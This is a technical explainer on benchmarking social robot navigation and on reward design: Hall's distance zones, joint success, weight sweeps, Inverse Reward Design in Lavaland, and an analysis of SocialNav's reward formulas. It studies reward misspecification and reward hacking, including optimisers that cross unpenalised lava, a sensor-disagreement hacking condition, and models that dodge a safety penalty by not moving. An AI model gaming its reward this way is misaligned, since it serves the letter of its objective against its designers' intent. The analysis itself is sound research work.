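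Most of the set distances come from the anthropologist Edward Hall. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a real robot, uses his zones: intimate up to 0.45 metres, personal up to 1.2, social up to 3.6 and public beyond that. But benchmarks use different limits for intrusions. Kapoor and colleagues count an intrusion below 0.45 metres, *The RoboSense Challenge* below 0.5, and *Beyond Isolation* (2026) below 1.2. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second passes a standing person at 0.8 metres. It spends 1.8 seconds within 1.2 metres of the person, or 2.6 per cent of a 70-second trip, but never comes within 0.5 metres, so the pass is an intrusion only under the limit in *Beyond Isolation*.

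The names of these measures can be misleading, because similar names can be scored in opposite ways. Soualhi and colleagues use "social compliance" for the share of time a robot spends inside a person's space, so lower is better, while higher is better for the competition's "personal space compliance". Francis and colleagues ask researchers to state the parameters of every such measure and fit them to the setting. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) also notes that a comfortable radius depends on location and culture.

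Distance alone does not show who made room. A robot that moves straight ahead may record an acceptable minimum distance because everyone else jumps aside. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) proposes measuring how much each party does to resolve a predicted conflict. In one test, a robot overtakes a woman who cannot see it. The robot's responsibility score is 100 per cent for avoiding the collision, but 64 per cent when the measure also requires it to stay out of her personal space, because it passes too close.

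Francis and colleagues report that several robots with a good record around their developers then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

Researchers also disagree about which trips should count. Soualhi and colleagues compute the social measures only on successful trips, because a collision cuts a trip short and distorts its minimum distance and time to collision. They report collisions separately. Trepella and colleagues use every trip in *RESONATE*, since the robot affects the people around it whether or not it arrives. In Soualhi and colleagues' simulated corridor, one robot trained without a social reward collided on 27 per cent of its trips, so its comfort scores left out all of those trips. Researchers could report both versions from the same data.

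### Combining the measures

*The RoboSense Challenge* ranks entries by a total score, 0.4 × SR + 0.3 × SPL + 0.3 × personal-space compliance. This makes ranking easy but lets a gain on one measure cancel a loss on another. Under this formula, on the empty lawn with the 50-metre reference, the diagonal would score 1.00 and the pavement 0.91. Personal-space compliance would be perfect on both routes because nobody is there to disturb.

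Joint success is the share of trips on which the robot completes the whole task without breaking any rule, so it allows no such exchange. The pavement route scores 1, and any route that touches the grass scores 0. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses joint success to test whether AI agents in a grid world can learn unfamiliar rules, and reports it next to plain task success, which shows how many completed tasks involved a violation.

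Joint success and DCR can differ widely for the same robot. A robot that arrives on 90 per cent of its trips, with those trips 95 per cent compliant on average, has a DCR of 0.855. Its joint success is 0 if it steps off the pavement briefly on every trip, but can be as high as 0.855 if it complies perfectly on most trips and spends the others entirely on forbidden ground.

A weakness of joint success is that it counts one step on the grass as heavily as a walk down a motorway. It also falls as trips get longer. If a robot had a 2 per cent chance of a violation in every 10 metres, 96 per cent of its 20-metre trips would be free of violations, but only 82 per cent of its 100-metre trips. A grid has exact cells, but the edge of a pavement on a street map may be off by several centimetres, so an outdoor benchmark would need to state a tolerance.

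### Asking people

All these numbers are proxies for people's opinions. Francis and colleagues call ratings by people who experienced the robot the gold standard, but they note that surveys are expensive and hard to repeat. Surveys are also sometimes unsuitable for an ablation, they add, because a robot with a component removed may be unsafe around people.

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) examined how well numerical measures can replace people's ratings of robot navigation. Seventy people watched top-down animations of 24 runs by a real robot and rated its unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. The researchers grouped the runs once by these ratings and once by measures such as path length and time in each of Hall's zones, and checked whether the groups matched. They concluded that the measures capture some aspects of the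 robot's behaviour but miss important subjective ones.

For *RESONATE*, 30 participants rated a robot they had walked near, over 320 runs in total. Their average age was 27 and most had some familiarity with robots, the kind of sample that Francis and colleagues warn may not represent the public. The benchmark left out policies trained by RL, mostly because they worked poorly outside simulation, so its ratings apply to conventional planners. Both studies took place on a laboratory floor and their questions were about movement near people, so neither would have revealed a tendency to cross lawns.

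*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) proposes training a model to predict human ratings of whole trips, taking the task and surroundings into account. Kabir and Mysorewala also favour learned measures and find that the field still has no unified set of measures. Such a model could account for lawns only if the raters could see the lawn and knew that the robot should stay off it.

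### Removing a term, sweeping its weight, plotting the frontier

Measuring the trade-off between efficiency and compliance requires training several robots with different rewards, because a single trained robot has only one score for each.

The design that takes the least work is an ablation of the social term. Soualhi and colleagues also tried two rival social terms in its place, which tests whether their own term does better than the alternatives as well as better than none. An ablation tests only the chosen weight, so it cannot show whether half the weight would have been enough or how much twice the weight would have hurt performance.

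To find those values, the researcher runs a weight sweep, training a robot at each of several weights and plotting every measure against the weight. Soualhi and colleagues did this for success, minimum distance, time in personal space and time to collision. The table lists the measures at each weight for the best lawn route, with a time penalty of 0.05 points per second as the only reason to hurry.

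| Penalty per metre of grass | Metres of grass | Length | SPL, 50 m reference | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 50 | 50 m | 1 | 0 |
| 0.015 | 47 | 50.8 m | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 0.020 | 43 | 52.2 m | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 70 m | 0.71 | 1 |

The best route switches abruptly at a penalty of about 0.0207, so a researcher who stopped at 0.020 would conclude that the penalty hardly works. The sweep also misses some possible routes. For example, a robot could cut across the grass from 20 metres before the corner to 20 metres after it. That trip would be 58.3 metres long, with 28.3 metres on grass, a DCR of 0.51 and an SPL of 0.86. No penalty makes this the single best route, but it would be the best route under a fixed limit of 28.3 metres of grass.

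The weights mean little outside one system, because a weight of 15 in one reward may have less effect than a weight of 0.1 in another. A frontier plot leaves out the weights and plots each trained robot as a point, with efficiency on one axis and compliance on the other. The frontier consists of the points that no other robot beats on one axis without losing on the other. Researchers can then compare two training methods fairly, since the better method reaches higher compliance at the same efficiency.

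However, the frontier depends on how efficiency is measured. With SPL and the 50-metre reference, every row of the table is on the frontier. With the 70-metre reference, every row has an SPL of 1, so only the pavement, which has the best DCR, stays on it. The trade-off seems to disappear, but the pavement still takes 20 seconds longer, so travel time would be a safer efficiency axis. The plot also leaves out anything not measured on its two axes, so a robot on the frontier for lawns could still be crowding pedestrians.

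### Seeds and intervals

Two robots trained with the same reward will not behave identically, because training depends on random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. The test trips are also only a sample. An interval around a score shows how much chance alone could have changed it.

Guo and colleagues' benchmark has 180 test trips, so a success rate of 85 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the trips come from only nine scenes and trips in the same scene resemble each other. SPL is also uncertain, because a failed trip scores zero. Tests with real robots are even smaller. *RESONATE* repeats each combination of controller and scenario five times, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about 50 per cent.

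More test trips cannot reduce the variation between training runs. Soualhi and colleagues trained each robot with three seeds. With one of the rival rewards, the success rate in the corridor averaged 67 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9 points between seeds. With only three runs, a standard 95 per cent interval for that average extends about 22 points either way, so the 5-point gap between this robot and the one with no social reward could easily be due to chance. Guo and colleagues give one figure for each version of SocialNav, with no interval.

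Sweeps and frontiers require many training runs. One run with Soualhi and colleagues' reward took 2.7 hours, so six weights with three seeds each would take about 49 hours for a single type of robot, and far longer for a large model. If a researcher trains only once at each weight and draws the frontier through the best points, it will pass through the luckiest runs and make the method look better than it is. Averaging over seeds before drawing the frontier avoids this. Testing every robot on the same trips, as Soualhi and colleagues did, also helps, because comparing robots trip by trip largely cancels out differences in trip difficulty.

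## Lavaland: a reward that never mentions the dangerous ground

A large enough penalty per metre keeps a robot off a lawn, but only if the designer thought to include lawns in the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the designer overlooks a type of terrain, and proposes a way for the robot to avoid that terrain anyway.

The test world, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The designer wants the robot to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. She tests her reward only on maps of dirt and grass, where it works well, so she never finds out how it handles lava. The robot then has to cross maps that are 5 per cent lava.

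### How the robot ends up in the lava

A made-up grid with two rows and five columns can show the problem. The robot starts at the left end of the bottom row and the target is at the right end. The three cells between them are grass, and the whole top row is dirt. The designer's reward gives 10 points for arriving and takes away 1 for each step and 2 for each grass cell. The straight route takes 4 steps, crosses 3 grass cells, and scores 0. The route along the top row takes 6 steps and scores 4, so the robot goes around the grass, as the designer wanted.

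On the next map, lava replaces the three grass cells. The designer would have subtracted 10 points for each lava cell the robot enters if she had thought of it, but the reward she wrote has no lava term, so lava has a weight of zero.

| Route | Steps | Training map, written reward | Lava map, written reward | Lava map, intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 0 | 6 | −24 |
| Around | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

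A robot that maximises the reward exactly as written now goes straight through the lava to save two steps. The designer could not have discovered this on the training map, because the robot takes the same path there whether or not the reward penalises lava.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design (IRD) starts from that last fact. The robot's program treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and takes into account where the designer tested it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour serves her real aims on the training map:

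P(written | intended) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the score, under the intended reward, of the path that the robot takes on the training map when it follows the written reward. The number β sets how reliable the designer is, and with β = 0 she picks a reward at random. To turn these values into probabilities, the program divides each by the sum over all the rewards she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended reward:

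P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended) × P(intended)

We first consider the grass, with β = 1 and two equally likely hypotheses, that the designer minds grass at 2 points per cell or that she doesn't mind it. She could have written the reward with or without a grass penalty, and she included it. If she minds grass, the robot takes a path worth 4 to her with the penalty and one worth 0 without it, so she includes the penalty with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰) = 0.98. If she doesn't mind grass, the penalty makes the robot take a needless detour worth 4 instead of a direct route worth 6, so the probability is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁶) = 0.12. Given that she included the penalty, the probability that she minds grass rises from 0.5 to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12) = 0.89.

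The same calculation leaves the probability that she minds lava at 0.5. She wrote no lava penalty, but adding one would not have changed the robot's path on the training map, so the probability that she leaves it out is 0.5 whether or not she minds lava. The program's estimate is now fairly certain for grass and unchanged for lava, which is correct for a robot trained on that map.

With many possible rewards, the sum in the first formula takes too much computation, because each reward requires working out a new path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a sample of rewards. The other treats the robot's behaviour on the training map as a set of β demonstrations and infers a reward from them.

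### Planning for the worst case

If the robot chooses the path with the highest average score over the two lava hypotheses, the straight route is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−24) = −9, so it goes around. But this depends on the starting probabilities. If the chance that the designer minds lava is set at only 5 per cent, the straight route averages 4.5 and the robot crosses. If a lava bonus of 10 is as likely as a lava penalty of 10, the average weight is zero and the robot behaves exactly like the literal optimiser.

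Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a cautious planner. It draws a sample of candidate rewards from the distribution and picks the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. In the example, as long as the sample includes the lava penalty, the lowest score is −24 for the straight route and 4 for the detour, whatever the probabilities, so the planner takes the detour.

Their planner can pick the worst-case reward once for the whole path or separately at each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, since it can use the candidate reward that is worst for lava at one step and the one that is worst for some other new ground at another. It also worked much better. The researchers suggest this is because a single sampled reward no longer has to contain the worst case for every kind of ground.

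### The four test conditions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared IRD with a literal optimiser in four versions of Lavaland. In the last two, the robot has no direct indicator of the terrain. It observes 50 noisy numbers whose pattern depends on the kind of ground.

| Condition | What the reward uses | What happens with lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, lava included | Training never tested the lava weight |
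| Reward hacking | Terrain readings from two sensors | One sensor reads lava as grass, the other as target |
| Raw observations | The 50 numbers directly | Lava gives unfamiliar numbers, so its reward is arbitrary |
| Classifier features | A classifier's verdict of dirt, grass or target | The classifier has no class for lava |

In the side-effects condition, the IRD robot avoided the lava. In the reward-hacking condition, it went less often to cells that only one sensor read as a target, because the two sensors had always agreed in training and so the training data didn't show which one the designer relied on. Results with raw observations were similar, even though the designer had forgotten lava and the robot had no indicator for it.

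Both robots did worse with the classifier. It was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell on a map as a target, which attracted the literal optimiser. Inference was also harder for the IRD program, because it considered training paths over terrain that the classifier had already labelled.

The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. DCR prevents this by scoring failed trips as zero. The researchers chose their planner by comparing several versions on the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, so the results on those conditions may be somewhat inflated. The raw-observation result is better evidence. It is also closer to a street robot's situation, since a camera provides pixels rather than terrain labels.

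### A general result on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when leaving something out of a reward must do harm. In their model, a state of the world s has L attributes that a person values, and her utility rises with each one. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. The robot's reward covers only J of the attributes, where J < L.

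Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward counts.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds for every incomplete reward that rises with the attributes it covers, and for every method of optimising it. In a worked example about online recommendations, with four attributes and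 a reward covering two, utility rose at first and later fell, whichever two the reward covered.

A lawn shortcut meets these assumptions only partly. The person values both a quick trip and untouched grass, and the two compete, since a longer cut across the grass saves more time. But once the robot takes the diagonal, which is the shortest possible route, trampling more grass saves no more time. The constraint is then no longer strictly increasing, so the first theorem's conclusion fails, and the robot crosses the lawn once and leaves the rest alone. One crossing also does limited damage, so utility cannot fall without limit. A traffic lane comes closer to the second theorem's requirement, because the worst outcome there is far worse.

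However, the reasoning behind the first theorem does apply. An optimiser sacrifices whatever the reward omits as long as doing so increases what the reward measures. On a street where the shortest route follows the pavement, a robot gains nothing by leaving the pavement, so the omission does no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when nobody has a list of the omitted attributes. The second is for a person to revise the reward at regular intervals. With no limits on the robot's behaviour, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. But regular revision can guarantee improvement until the most valued attributes matter equally, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough and sacrifices an omitted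 attribute only when this helps with a rewarded one.

### Where caution fails

A cautious IRD robot avoids harmless new ground as well as lava. If the three cells on the small grid were rubber matting, the robot would face the same uncertainty and go around them. Because its worst case for the straight route is −24, it would accept a detour of up to 33 steps to avoid a 4-step walk over the matting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would even avoid "a giant pot of gold". Street robots often encounter new surfaces, such as metal ramps over roadworks, so this caution could make them impractical.

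IRD is also little help with ground that was present in training. Suppose the designer tests her robot on the grass map, writes no grass penalty, and doesn't notice the robot crossing the grass. With the same numbers as before, IRD lowers the probability that she minds the robot crossing grass from 0.5 to 0.02, because the formula assumes that she judged the robot's behaviour on that map and was mostly satisfied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and does not cover systematic mistakes. A team makes this kind of mistake if it trains a robot on streets full of lawns and never considers lawns.

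The program also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the intended one. In the experiments, these were all weighted sums of the features. If the features were colours, probably no weighted sum would express the designer's wishes about terrain. An ornamental lawn and a lawn for sitting on pose the same problem, because the robot may not measure anything that distinguishes them. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell described a separate experiment in which a robot inferred a person's aims from her instructions. When the researchers hid relevant features from the robot, it could be "confidently wrong" and disobey her, sometimes in the first round. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out.

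*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts, since neither can cover every case. People fill the gaps in contracts partly by counting it against an action if their community considers it wrong, and the paper argues that robots will need technical tools to do the same. For a street robot, that would mean learning about lawns from how people generally treat them as well as from its designer's reward.

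### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the main way past these limits. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for doing this. The program shows the designer a small set of candidate rewards, she picks the one whose behaviour she likes best, and the program updates its probabilities. It chooses each set to gain as much information as possible.

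Small sets help because they can leave out the best option. On the grass map, plain IRD learns only that the dirt detour is best. If a question offers only two worse routes, the designer's answer shows which faults they mind more. In the experiments, even randomly chosen small sets led to better behaviour on new maps than plain IRD after as few as five questions. But the questions concerned a single training environment, and Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from that environment, such as lava.

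*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the program propose new environments instead. The program looks for an environment that would reveal the most about the intended reward, often one where the current reward fails, and the designer revises the reward to handle it. In a simplified lane-merging task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments faster than the alternatives. He and Dragan tested the method with both robotics experts and simulated designers. It could expose the missing lava penalty before the robot is in use, but only if the program can generate maps with lava. They note that it works best when the development environments include everything the robot will encounter later.

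*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to the designer with cautious planning for robots already in use. The robot collects the environments it encounters in batches, and the designer answers each question separately for every environment in the batch. On 12-by-12 grids, this method identified the intended reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers, depending on how Liampas divided the environments into batches. Liampas's version of the single-environment method came close after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. When each batch introduced new features, as if the robot kept encountering new kinds of ground, the batch method needed about 40 answers.

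Until it received answers, the cautious robot took very safe routes with much lower rewards, and sometimes it stayed near its starting point. Liampas calls the underlying problem "blindness to success". The answers came from a program that had the intended reward and usually chose correctly. A real designer would have to compare the paths herself, and to protect a lawn, she would have to notice that one of the paths crosses it.

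## SocialNav: a street-navigation model and its four reward terms

The Lavaland designer overlooked lava, but SocialNav's reward uses a map that marks lawns, traffic lanes and bike lanes as forbidden. Whether this keeps a robot off the grass depends on how the reward turns the map into a score and how heavily it weights that score relative to the other terms. Guo and colleagues at Amap and Zhejiang University published the formulas for all four terms, so anyone can calculate what a shortcut gains or loses on each.

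### A vision-language model and a path generator

SocialNav has two parts, the Brain Module and the Action Expert. The Brain Module is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Guo and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-VL, an existing model with about 3 billion parameters. The Brain Module can outline the permitted ground in an image, answer questions about the scene, and write out step-by-step reasoning for a move. The Action Expert is the flow policy that generates the five waypoints.

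The path generator receives features from the vision-language model's last layer, which are lists of numbers that encode the scene. It does not receive the outlines of permitted ground or the written reasoning. In the published design, no later step checks the waypoints against those outlines and removes any that fall on a lawn. The robot therefore avoids the lawn only if training has linked the features to paths that go around it.

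In one published example of the written reasoning, the robot is at a street corner and its destination is ahead and to the right. Safety comes first, then social compliance, then efficiency. The model chooses the crosswalk straight ahead, where the pedestrian light is green, because the direct line would enter the road. This ordering is strict, but the reward used to train the path generator is a weighted sum, which allows trade-offs.

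### Seven million samples and three training stages

Guo and colleagues assembled about 7 million training samples. The first three rows of the table contain paths, and the others contain images with text or outlines.

| Data | Samples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Video paths | 2.0 million | 3D reconstructions of public videos of city walks |
| Simulated paths | 1.7 million | More than 4,490 3D scenes and a simulated city |
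| Robot paths | 340,000 | Recordings from real robots |
| Permitted ground | 1.2 million | Images with outlines drawn by hand |
| Written reasoning | 825,000 | Text from a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL |
| General questions | 1 million | Existing collections of questions about images |

The video paths show where people carrying cameras walked, and some of them presumably crossed roads where they shouldn't have. The standard simulated paths stay on permitted ground. The researchers drew a network of lines along the middle of that ground, picked a start and a goal more than 50 metres apart, and connected them with A*, a shortest-path search algorithm. The expert path in simulation is therefore the shortest route along the network, which may be much longer than the shortest route a robot could physically take.

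The first training stage adjusts both parts of the model, using the video, simulated, and image-and-text data. The second adjusts only the path generator, using the robot paths to suit it to how real robots move. Both stages train the generator by imitation. The third stage uses an RL method called SAFE-GRPO and again adjusts only the path generator. It takes place in SocCity, a simulated city of 3.37 square kilometres. The city's 3D models came with labels for every kind of ground, so the training program can look up the surface under any waypoint.

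Leaving the vision-language model unchanged preserves what it learned earlier but limits what RL can correct. If the model's features are the same for a gravel walk and a smooth cycle lane, no reward can train the path generator to treat them differently. The third stage also uses a learning rate one hundredth of that in the first stage, so each update makes much smaller changes.

### How noise produces different paths

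The path generator starts from ten random numbers, two coordinates for each of five waypoints, and turns them into a path in five steps. At each step, the network calculates a velocity for every number, and the program moves the number accordingly. SAFE-GRPO adds a random nudge at each step:

new value = old value + v × Δt + σ × √Δt × ε

Here v is the velocity, Δt is the step size, ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the noise strength.

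SAFE-GRPO is modelled on Liu and colleagues' method for image generators. They needed the noise partly for variety and partly to calculate probabilities. GRPO compares how probable each output is under the updated policy and under the old one. Calculating these probabilities takes a lot of computation if the generator has no randomness after the start. With the noise, each step is a draw from a normal distribution centred on the value it would otherwise have reached, and a short formula gives its probability. Training can then make the steps that led to a high-scoring path more probable.

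Adding noise alone would also spread the finished outputs more widely than the original generator does. Liu and colleagues prevent this by adding a correction to the velocity, which keeps the overall distribution of outputs the same. The equation Guo and colleagues print has no such correction. Either they left it out for brevity, or their training paths spread more widely than the generator's usual ones.

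All the paths in a group use the same vision-language model encoding of the scene, so they differ only in where the robot goes. Suppose the nudge at each of the five steps moves a waypoint sideways with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and later steps do not undo it. Its final position then has a standard deviation of √5 × 10, or about 22 centimetres. Paths this close together will usually all be on the same pavement. Different starting numbers can produce larger differences, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

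Guo and colleagues do not give the value of σ or the number of paths in a group. If the noise is small, training mostly compares similar paths, and the direction in which the policy changes depends on how steeply each reward term rises or falls near the paths the policy already produces.

### The four formulas

The total reward is

R = R_social + λ_expert × R_expert + λ_smooth × R_smooth + λ_eff × R_eff

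where each λ is a weight and the social term has a weight of 1. Three of the terms compare the generated path with the expert path for the same scene. In the formulas from Guo and colleagues, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0:

R_social = 2 × S((c − c*) / 0.5)

R_expert = 0.7 × exp(−e / 1.0) + 0.3 × (1 + cos θ) / 2

R_smooth = exp(−s / 0.8)

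R_eff = 2 × S((n − n*) / 5)

All lengths are in metres, and a star marks the expert's value.

- c is the average clearance of the waypoints, where the clearance of a point is its distance from the nearest forbidden cell on the map.
- e is the average distance between each waypoint and the matching waypoint on the expert path.
- θ is the average difference in direction. The published definition is slightly ambiguous, but the natural reading is that it compares each step with the matching step of the expert.
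- s is the standard deviation of the step lengths.
- n is the net displacement, the straight-line distance between the start and end of the path.

A path that matches the expert's and has even steps scores 1 on every term. The sigmoid's slope at zero is 1/4, so near the expert path the social term changes by 2 × (1/4) / 0.5 = 1.0 per metre of clearance, and the efficiency term changes by 2 × (1/4) / 5 = 0.1 per metre of displacement.

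| Term | Range | Slope near the expert path, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 0 to 2 | 1.0 per metre of clearance |
| Expert similarity | 0 to 1 | 0.7 per metre of deviation (distance part) |
| Smoothness | 0 to 1 | 1.25 per metre of variation in step length |
| Efficiency | 0 to 2 | 0.1 per metre of displacement |

The smoothness term measures only step lengths, so a path that turns a right angle at every waypoint can still score 1. It also penalizes stopping to let someone pass. If the robot moves 2 metres in 1-metre steps and then stops for a passer-by, it scores about 0.58 for smoothness. If the expert path continues straight for 5 metres, the robot also scores only 0.71 for efficiency. Expert paths come from a planner on a fixed network, so they presumably do not stop for passers-by.

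### What average clearance misses

The social term uses a map of the ground and does not separately measure distance from people. Guo and colleagues built the map for SocCity from its ground labels, and they leave conventions other than where the robot may go to future work.

Because the social term averages clearance over the waypoints, plenty of room at one waypoint can make up for a violation at another. For example, an expert might walk along the middle of a pavement 2 metres wide, with a clearance of 1 metre. Beside the pavement is a cycle lane 1 metre wide, and beyond that a large plaza. If the robot instead turns and goes straight across the lane, its first two waypoints are on the lane's edges, where its clearance is 0. The next three are in the plaza, with clearances of 1, 2 and 3 metres. The robot's average gives it a social score of 1.20, compared with 1.00 for the expert's legal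 path. At equal weights, the expert term outweighs this gain because the robot's path is so different from the expert's.

The social term also gives no extra reward for being closer to permitted ground when the whole path is on forbidden ground. Guo and colleagues define clearance only for permitted cells, and the usual way of calculating such a map gives every forbidden cell a clearance of 0. If all five waypoints are on a lawn and the expert's clearance is 1 metre, the social term is 2 × S(−2) = 0.24, whether the robot is 1 metre from the pavement or 20. When every path in a group is on the lawn, each gets the same 0.24, and subtracting the mean removes it.

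That leaves the expert term to bring the robot back, and its distance part hardly changes at such a distance. Reducing the average deviation from 5 metres to 4 adds less than 0.01. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify this difference if the paths scored the same on everything else, but a small difference in smoothness or efficiency could easily hide it.

The social term is never negative, and a robot that leaves permitted ground always loses less than 1 point relative to the expert path. *ABot-N0* (2026), a technical report on a later navigation model from Amap, uses SAFE-GRPO with the same four kinds of term but describes "a heavy penalty" for crossing restricted zones. That doesn't fit the formula for SocialNav, so Amap may have changed the formula or be describing it loosely. The report also lists pedestrians among the restricted zones.

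*ABot-N1* (2026), which covers the next model in the series, does give a different formula. The model has a slower part that marks points in the camera images for the robot to walk towards, and a faster part that generates the waypoints. GRPO trains the slower part. Its safety term uses the smallest clearance d among the marked points instead of an average:

R_safety = −α if d ≥ d_safe, and −α × exp(β × (d_safe − d)) if d < d_safe

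A robot with enough room can pass through a doorway without an extra penalty. The penalty grows quickly as a point approaches forbidden ground. A point fully inside forbidden ground receives a large fixed penalty, so generous clearance elsewhere can no longer make up for a violation. However, a fixed penalty still gives a robot deep inside a lawn no information about which way to go.

Such a steep penalty causes other problems, which *ABot-N1* also describes. A model can avoid the penalty by marking no target or by not moving at all, so the developers add a large penalty for missing predictions and keep the target and safety terms similar in size. They also discard training scenes where the sampled points are too close to forbidden ground, because variation in the safety term would overwhelm the reward for marking the right target. Of the remaining scenes, half are well clear of forbidden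 ground, 30 per cent are near it, and 20 per cent are in the most dangerous zone.

### Net displacement and the goal

SocialNav's efficiency term rewards the robot for ending its short path far from where it started, in any direction. Unlike a progress reward, it does not refer to the goal.

On the lawn of 40 by 30 metres, a progress reward over the first 5 metres favours the diagonal over the pavement. SocialNav's efficiency term is 1 for both, because both paths are straight over that distance and so have a net displacement of 5 metres. It would also be 1 for a robot that walked 5 metres directly away from the goal. Scoring the whole trip would not favour the diagonal either, because both routes have the same start and end, and so the same net displacement.

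The term can favour a shortcut only if the expert path bends within the five waypoints or the robot takes longer steps than the expert. If their steps are the same length, the possible gain is small. Even if the expert path doubled back to its starting point, a straight 5-metre path would score 2 × S(1) = 1.46, a gain of 0.46.

### Three paths around a corner

Efficiency is therefore most likely to conflict with the rules at a corner. Suppose a pavement 2 metres wide turns 90 degrees to the right, with a lawn on the inside of the bend and a road on the outside. The robot is in the middle of the pavement and takes 1-metre steps, close to the spacing in a published example of SocialNav's position data. The expert path goes 3 metres forward and then 2 metres to the right, always keeping a clearance of 1 metre.

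One alternative stays on the pavement and rounds the corner, going 2 metres forward, 1 metre diagonally and 2 metres to the right. The other goes diagonally for all 5 metres and crosses 1.4 metres of lawn. The table gives each path's unweighted scores.

| | Expert path | Rounded corner | Straight across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clearance | 1.00 m | 0.84 m | 0.34 m |
| Average deviation | 0 m | 0.46 m | 1.61 m |
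| Net displacement | 3.61 m | 3.83 m | 5.00 m |
| Social | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Expert similarity | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Smoothness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Efficiency | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **4.00** | **3.60** | **2.96** |
| **Total without social term** | **3.00** | **2.76** | **2.53** |

The rounded path loses 0.16 on the social term although it never leaves the pavement, because the term measures how far the robot stays from the pavement's edge. A robot that stayed on the pavement but travelled 30 centimetres from the edge the whole way would score 0.40, slightly less than the robot that crossed the lawn. A higher social reward therefore doesn't always mean a higher DCR, the share of distance on permitted ground.

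With equal weights, the expert path scores higher than crossing the lawn even without the social term, because the crossing gains only 0.14 on efficiency and loses 0.60 on similarity to the expert. The expert path in simulation always stays on permitted ground, so the expert term indirectly enforces the same rules as the social term. *ABot-N0* describes its version of the expert term as a guard against reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward.

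### What the missing weights decide

Guo and colleagues report that without the social term, the robot took "shorter but socially risky shortcuts". At equal weights, the expert term has a stronger pull than the efficiency reward, at least at the corner, so the formulas do not support the natural explanation that the efficiency reward drew the robot across forbidden ground.

The explanation can work with other weights. Without the social term, crossing the lawn scores higher than the expert path if λ_eff × 0.14 is greater than λ_expert × 0.60, which requires an efficiency weight more than about 4.4 times the expert weight. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change GRPO's advantages.

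With the social term, crossing the lawn lowers the score by another 0.58. If the expert weight is 1, the lawn then scores higher than the expert path only when the efficiency weight exceeds 8.5. So for an efficiency weight between 4.4 and 8.5, the robot would score best on the pavement with the social term and on the lawn without it. If the expert weight is only 0.1, the range is 0.44 to 4.6, which includes an efficiency weight of 1. A low expert weight would therefore be enough for the social term to determine which route scores best, even without an unusually high efficiency weight.

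Even then, the policy might not learn the shortcut. The rounded corner gains so little displacement that it scores higher than the expert path only if the efficiency weight is at least 11.7 times the expert weight. At a ratio of 6, with no social term, the straight crossing scores highest and the rounded corner lowest. A policy that samples only small variations on the expert path would then learn to stay close to that path, even though the straight crossing scores higher. It would learn the shortcut only if some of its sampled paths went far onto the lawn.

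Guo and colleagues do not publish the three λ values used to combine the reward terms. The supplement gives only the constants inside each formula and the optimizer's settings. In the abstract of their conference version, they promise public data and code. However, a January 2026 copy of their project page has no training code that would supply the values, and there appears to be no public release elsewhere. *ABot-N0* and *ABot-N1* also leave their reward weights unspecified, though those in *ABot-N1* add up to 1.

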